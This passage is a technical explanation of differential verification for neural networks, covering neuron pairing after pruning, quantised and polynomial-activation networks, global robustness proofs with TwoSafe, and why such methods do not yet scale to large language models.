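If pruning removes a whole neuron, a row of zeros fills up the narrower layer, and the position of that row matters. Let

f1 = 0.1·ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2),

with both inputs between −1 and 1, and delete the first neuron to obtain f2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). If the row of zeros takes the deleted neuron's place, the remaining neurons form an identical pair, and the differential zonotope D contains only what the deleted neuron contributed. The bounds are −0.10 and 0.20, close to the true range of 0 to 0.20.

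If the remaining neuron moves to first place and the zeros go at the end, the verifier pairs ReLU(x1 + x2) with ReLU(x1 − x2), and ReLU(x1 − x2) with 0. The bounds then widen to −1.10 and 1.20, the same as for the naive difference.

Reordering alone can make the differential bounds worse than the naive ones. Let

f1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2),

and let f2 have the same two neurons in the opposite order, each with its own output weight. The two networks compute the same function, so the true difference is 0 everywhere. The verifier proceeds as follows:

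1. Before ReLU, the first pair differs by (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2 and the second by −2x2, so D holds 2e2 and −2e2.
2. All the neurons are unstable, and both differences range from −2 to 2. The ReLU step therefore has slope 0.5 and adds an error of weight 1 to each pair, which gives e2 + e5 and −e2 + e6.
3. The output weights are (1, 2) in f1 and (2, 1) in f2. Multiplying D by f1's weights gives −e2 + e5 + 2e6.
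4. The weight change, (−1, 1), multiplies f2's neurons and contributes e2 − 0.5e7 + 0.5e8, where e7 and e8 are the ReLU errors of f2's first and second neurons.

The sum is e5 + 2e6 − 0.5e7 + 0.5e8, with bounds of −4 and 4. The naive difference is 0.5e3 + e4 − e7 − 0.5e8, where e3 and e4 are f1's errors, with bounds of −3 and 3. Each network's output ranges from 0 to 4, so subtracting the exact output ranges also gives −4 to 4.

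The differential step doesn't help here because the difference between the paired neurons ranges as widely as the neurons do. The step also introduces two new variables, e5 and e6, which can't cancel in the next layer. The naive difference keeps e7 and e8, so some of their contributions cancel.

Rescaling a neuron causes a similar problem. Since ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weight out of it doesn't change the function. But for f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and f2 = 0.5·ReLU(2x1 − 2x2), the differential bounds are −1 and 2, which are looser than the naive bounds of −1 and 1.

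If someone knows how the neurons correspond, they can fix both problems by moving f2's neurons, together with their weights, back into f1's order. In the reordered example, all weight differences then become zero and D stays zero. Reordering doesn't change the function f2 computes in exact arithmetic, so a mistaken match can't cause a false proof and only makes the bounds looser.

To limit the effect of poor pairings, a verifier can also compute the naive difference alongside D and use the tighter bound for each output. Both enclosures are sound, and the verifier already has the two zonotopes it needs to compute the naive difference.

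### Separately trained and distilled networks

Two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with their neurons in unrelated orders, even if they learn similar functions. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm has no step for matching neurons. Their benchmarks don't need one, since pruning and retraining leave each surviving neuron in its place.

Methods for merging networks match neurons by their weights or by their activity on sample inputs before averaging the two models. For a single layer, a standard assignment algorithm can quickly find the pairing with the smallest total weight difference. But the layers can't be matched independently, because reordering one layer's neurons also reorders the next layer's input weights.

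Alignment would recover only part of the advantage. Suppose the best partner for ReLU(x1 − x2) is ReLU(0.6x1 − 1.3x2). Their inputs differ by 0.4x1 + 0.3x2, which lies between −0.7 and 0.7, and the differential zonotope gives the same bounds for the difference after ReLU. These are about twice as tight as the naive bounds of −1.30 and 1.35, compared with ten times as tight in the running example, where only one weight had changed by 0.1. In a deeper network, the large weight differences would also carry f2's approximation errors into D at every affine step. Separately trained networks therefore suit the method poorly even after alignment, and they may differ by more than a useful tolerance anyway.

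Distillation adds another difficulty because a student may have fewer layers than its teacher. Identity layers could make the depths equal, but the teacher's neurons still wouldn't have similar counterparts in the student. MILPEquiv, NNEquiv and product networks don't need such counterparts, so they can at least be tried on these pairs. Someone who needs a small network and a proof of equivalence therefore has a reason to prune the original instead of distilling it.

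### Quantised networks

Quantisation is a better fit because it leaves every neuron in place. If it only rounds the weights, the result is still a ReLU network with slightly different weights, so VeryDiff's rules apply unchanged. A fully quantised network also rounds the values passed between layers so that the hardware can work with integers.

The argument behind the ReLU step does not apply to that second kind of rounding, because it relies on a function never enlarging a difference. With a step of 0.01, the inputs 0.0049 and 0.0051 round to 0 and 0.01, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes 0.01. A differential verifier therefore has to treat rounding as an additional error. Rounding to the nearest step changes a value by at most half a step, so a new variable of weight 0.005 in both Z2 and D covers this error. In the running example, rounding f2's output this way would widen the bounds from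 ±0.1 to ±0.105. A deeper network adds such an error at every rounded neuron, and values too large for the format need separate treatment.

The 2023 tool QEBVerif handles fully quantised networks directly. According to Athavale and colleagues, it passes the difference between the original and the quantised network from layer to layer, as ReluDiff and VeryDiff do. The two networks receive the same input in different units, and a fixed rescaling converts between them. Teuber and colleagues describe QEBVerif as sound and complete for this task, but too specialised to run on their pruned networks.

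### Polynomials in place of ReLU

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server run a network on a client's data without decrypting it. CKKS, the most common scheme for neural networks, can only add, multiply and rotate arrays of encrypted numbers, so it can't compute ReLU. Engineers therefore keep the network's weights and change only its activation function, replacing ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it on a chosen interval.

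Kern, Manino and Sinz (2026) extended VeryDiff to this comparison in *Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks*. Their tool, ZonoPoly, accepts only ReLU networks as originals. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* adds support for smooth activation functions such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU.

The choice of interval matters because a high-degree polynomial grows very quickly outside the interval it fits. If one neuron's input leaves its interval, the resulting value can overwhelm later layers and make the decrypted output useless. Engineers usually choose the intervals by running sample data through the network. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* tests this practice on a digit classifier whose intervals came from one collection of handwritten digits. On a second collection, 5.18% of the unaltered images pushed some neuron outside its interval.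 With small rotations, shifts and added noise, the share rose to 12.3%. For a larger network that classifies photographs, 46.7% of images pushed some neuron outside its interval when slightly perturbed.

The method works forward through the network, one layer at a time. At each layer, a general verifier computes an interval for each neuron that provably contains all its possible inputs, taking into account the errors of the polynomials already chosen for earlier layers. The method then fits a polynomial for each neuron over its interval and bounds the polynomial's largest error. In the tests, no image produced a neuron input outside these intervals.

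VeryDiff then bounds how much the polynomial network's output can differ from the original's. The two networks have the same weights, so the affine step only multiplies D by those weights, and new differences arise only at the activations. Suppose that two inputs to a function with slope between 0 and 1 differ by d, where d is between −0.1 and 0.1. If both networks apply the function itself, the difference between the outputs lies within 0.5d ± 0.05. If one network replaces the function with a polynomial that deviates from it by at most 0.01, the range widens to 0.5d ± 0.06.

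The verified bounds depend heavily on the original's activation function:

| Task and hidden layers | Polynomial degree | Sampled output range (GELU) | Error bound, ReLU | Error bound, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home credit: 64, 32 | 27 | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.0000038 |
| Digits: 4 × 256 | 119 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 2.93 | 0.00031 |
| Digits: 6 × 256 | 119 | −40.3 to 16.7 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
| Photographs: 900, 392, 144, 256 | 247 | −13.9 to 17.2 | 49.08 | 0.93 |
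| Photographs: 1,800, 784, 288, 256 | 247 | −14.7 to 20.3 | 111.40 | 18.64 |

Because polynomials are smooth, they need a very high degree to approximate ReLU closely near its kink, whereas their error for GELU shrinks quickly as the degree rises. For the smaller digit network with GELU, the bound guarantees that the two networks predict the same class wherever the original's margin exceeds 0.00062. With ReLU, the margin must exceed 5.86, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.997.

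For the largest network in the table, even the GELU bound is almost useless, because two outputs could differ by 18.64 and still both lie in the usual range. The polynomial network works much better than this bound suggests, with a measured accuracy of 75.13% compared with 77.28% for the original. The proofs don't cover the random noise that the encryption adds, which was only about 10^−7 in the tests on digits.

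### One network on two nearby inputs

Differential zonotopes can also compare two runs of a single network, as Athavale and colleagues do with TwoSafe. A network is locally robust at an input if no small change to that input alters the predicted class. Global robustness requires the same for every input in a large region, so a proof has to cover every pair of nearby inputs in that region.

Pairing neurons is not a problem in this setting, since each neuron is paired with itself. W1 − W2 is zero at every affine step, so the step only multiplies the difference by the weights. However, D can no longer start at zero, because the two inputs may differ by up to a limit η.

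#### Starting zonotopes that fail

Take one input variable with values between 0 and 1 and η = 0.1. Let x be its value in the first run and y its value in the second. The starting forms should allow exactly those pairs in which both values lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues show that the obvious choices don't achieve this:

| Form for x | Form for y | Form for x − y | Problem |
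|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.5e1 | 0.5 + 0.5e1 | 0.1e2 | misses all unequal pairs |
| 0.5 + 0.5e1 | 0.5 + 0.5e2 | 0.5e1 − 0.5e2 | allows differences up to 1 |
| 0.5 + 0.5e1 | 0.5 + 0.5e2 | 0.1e3 | loses the link between D and the inputs |
| 0.5 + 0.5e1 | 0.5 + 0.5e1 + 0.1e2 | −0.1e2 | lets y range from −0.1 to 1.1 |

The choice in the first row is unsound. The verifier covers a pair (x, y) only if one assignment of the variables satisfies all three forms. The forms for x and y are identical, so x − y is always 0, even though the last form alone permits differences of up to 0.1. The verifier would therefore miss x = 0 with y = 0.1 and could report a false proof.

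The other three are sound but imprecise. With the second, a linear program (LP) at the end could restore the limit of 0.1, but by then every ReLU step would have used a difference ten times too large. The third gives the right range for x − y at the start, but its bounds become too wide when a ReLU step combines D with one of the inputs, as happens when one neuron is unstable and the other is positive. For example, the computed bounds for (x − y) − 0.5x are −0.6 and 0.1, although its true range is −0.55 to 0.05.

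The fourth choice includes inputs outside the region, such as x = 0 with y = −0.1. A violation there would count against the network even though the input can't occur. Reducing the weight of e1 to 0.4 in both forms would keep y inside the region, but x would then range only from 0.1 to 0.9, making the analysis unsound again.

#### The halo encoding

TwoSafe uses one shared variable for the approximate position of both inputs and a separate small variable for each:

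- x = 0.5 + 0.45e1 + 0.05e2
- y = 0.5 + 0.45e1 + 0.05e3
- x − y = 0.05e2 − 0.05e3

Both x and y range from exactly 0 to 1, and their difference ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. The shared part, 0.5 + 0.45e1, is a point between 0.05 and 0.95, and each input can differ from it by up to 0.05. Athavale and colleagues call the area around this point a halo, and the whole construction a differential halo zonotope. For an input range with centre c and half-width r, the shared variable has weight r − η/2 and each separate variable has weight η/2.

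The encoding allows exactly the intended pairs. If x and y differ by at most 0.1, both lie within 0.05 of their midpoint, which can serve as the shared point. If the midpoint is below 0.05, then x and y are both below 0.1, so the shared point can be 0.05 instead. The same reasoning applies at the upper end. The expression (x − y) − 0.5x now has exact bounds of −0.55 and 0.05.

The differential step gives tighter bounds even after a single ReLU. One example is the neuron ReLU(x1 − x2), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and each can change by up to 0.1 between two runs. Before ReLU, the runs differ by at most 0.2. After ReLU, the differential step still bounds the difference by −0.2 and 0.2, which is exact, while subtracting separate analyses of the two runs gives bounds of −1.1 and 1.1.

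TwoSafe splits the region by halving the range of a variable in the zonotope. If it instead cut the input range at 0.5 and examined each half separately, the pair x = 0.48 and y = 0.52 would belong to neither half, and a violation there would go unnoticed. Halving the range of e1 produces one part in which x and y range from 0 to 0.55 and another in which they range from 0.45 to 1. The overlap ensures that every allowed pair lies in at least one part.

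#### Two confidence properties

The 2024 work on single networks uses an asymmetric confidence condition. If the network classifies x with confidence above δ, it must assign the same class to every y within η of x, however low its confidence for y.

Athavale and colleagues add a symmetric version, which requires the same class only if the confidence exceeds δ on both inputs. Suppose a network recognises a dog with 0.95 confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it predict a cat with 0.60 confidence. For δ = 0.8, this violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version is enough if the system passes every prediction with confidence below 0.8 to a person. An attacker could still force such referrals, but couldn't get a confident wrong answer by slightly altering an image that the network had confidently classified correctly.

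The symmetric property can be much weaker than the asymmetric one. For example, a classifier with a single input z and outputs z and 0 reaches a confidence of 0.75 when z is at least 1.10 or at most −1.10, so confident inputs of different classes lie at least 2.20 apart. The symmetric property therefore holds for η = 1.5 and δ = 0.75, but the asymmetric one fails because moving z from 1.1 to −0.4 changes the class. A network with the asymmetric property for some δ also has the symmetric property for that δ and every higher one.

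TwoSafe checks either property by solving LPs like VeryDiff's, but with a required margin for the second run as well. This margin is 0 for the asymmetric property. Each LP tests whether the first run can predict class j while the second predicts a different class k, each by its required margin. If none of these LPs has a solution, the property holds.

#### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.99, with a limit of two hours per query. The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved:

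| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | η | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Collider | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The 2024 method, which gives Marabou a product network, proved only the claims about the law school network. It ran out of time or returned spurious counterexamples on the collider and ACAS networks, and it ran out of memory on the activity network.

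The activity network, which infers from 561 sensor readings whether someone is walking or standing, was the largest network and one of the easiest to verify. TwoSafe needed 1.4 seconds for the asymmetric property at δ = 0.6 and η = 0.001, and proved all its claims about this network without splitting. The network's training penalised large weights, which tends to make verification easier, so a network of the same size trained without this penalty might be much harder. The ACAS network has fewer neurons but more layers, and proving the symmetric property at δ = 0.6 took almost two hours and 168,798 splits.

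Not all of the "global" proofs cover the full input range. Those for the activity network cover the whole normalised range, but for ACAS, three of the five inputs stay within intervals less than 0.08 wide, so the proofs cover only a small part of the inputs the network might receive. The tool also found no ACAS input that reaches the required confidence, so those guarantees may hold only because no such input exists. It did find such inputs in the other three cases.

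The permitted changes are also small. On the activity network, η = 0.01 is 0.5% of each sensor's range. With this η, TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric property at δ = 0.6 and reached no verdict at δ = 0.7 or 0.8.

### Large language models

All of these networks are much smaller than language models. The digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons has about 400,000 weights, while a language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, has about 17,500 times as many.

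Memory alone would be a serious obstacle. Suppose such a model has 32 layers with 11,000 hidden neurons each, and every neuron adds one error variable. By the last layer, a zonotope would have 352,000 variables for each of 11,000 neurons. At four bytes per number, one zonotope for a single token (a unit of text) would take about 15 gigabytes. The bounds would probably become meaningless long before the last layer, as they did for the larger photograph network after four hidden layers. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* also predicts loose bounds on deeper networks.

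Language models also use operations that the affine and ReLU rules don't cover. For example, attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, multiplies computed values by one another. The choice of input region is also unclear, because text consists of separate tokens and most points in a box around their numerical representations don't correspond to any text. And because each token the model generates is added to its input, a tiny numerical difference that changes one token can alter everything after it.

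#### Proving that two implementations agree

Checking whether two programs compute the same language model equivalently remains manageable at this scale, because the model itself does not change. Developers often run a model in both HuggingFace Transformers, which provides reference implementations, and vLLM, which is built for speed. The two programs use the same weights but may arrange them differently, combine several operations into one, or call specialised GPU code. A mistake in reimplementing the model can produce wrong outputs without any error message.

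Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, present Emerge, a tool that compares the two programs' computation graphs. A computation graph has a node for each operation and shows which results feed into which later operations. Emerge works in steps:

1. It puts both graphs into a shared structure, an e-graph, that groups nodes known to compute the same thing. At first it groups only matching inputs and weights.
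2. It runs both programs on the same input and looks for ungrouped nodes with nearly equal results.
3. For such a pair, it tries to find a general rule that explains the match.
4. It checks the rule, merges the two nodes, and then merges any later nodes that apply the same operation to inputs already known to be equal.

Emerge classifies the implementations as equivalent if their final outputs are in the same group. In one example, one program splits an array into pieces of length 512, and the other splits it into three equal pieces. Emerge finds the rule that these operations agree when the array has length 3 × 512, then proves this rule with a logical solver.

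This approach doesn't have to enclose the values neurons can take, so approximation errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. Language models also repeat the same kind of layer many times, and a rule found in one layer can be reused in the others.

However, Emerge doesn't prove every step. The solver can't analyse specialised code whose inner workings are hidden, including the combined attention operation in vLLM. Emerge instead tests the rule for such operations on random inputs, so it could miss a rare disagreement. In the evaluation by Zhan and colleagues, Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems that the developers confirmed.

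Emerge can't replace differential verification for a pruned model. Pruning changes the function, so no valid rule could merge the two models' outputs. Emerge can show that a new program faithfully implements the original model, but it can't bound how much the pruned model's outputs differ from the original's.

#### Measuring changed answers

The owner of a compressed language model can therefore only test how closely it matches the original. The simplest test is to give both models the same prompts and count how often their answers differ, because models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many prompts. This is easy with multiple-choice questions. For free text, the owner can give both models the same preceding text at each step and compare their probabilities for the next token, so that one early difference does not affect all later comparisons.

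Measurement can support a statistical claim. If an owner draws 3,000 prompts at random from those the model will receive and finds no changed answers, the true rate of changed answers is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The claim no longer holds if users start to send different kinds of prompts, and even a rate of 0.1% means a thousand changed answers in every million. A low average rate also offers little protection against someone who searches for inputs on which the models disagree.
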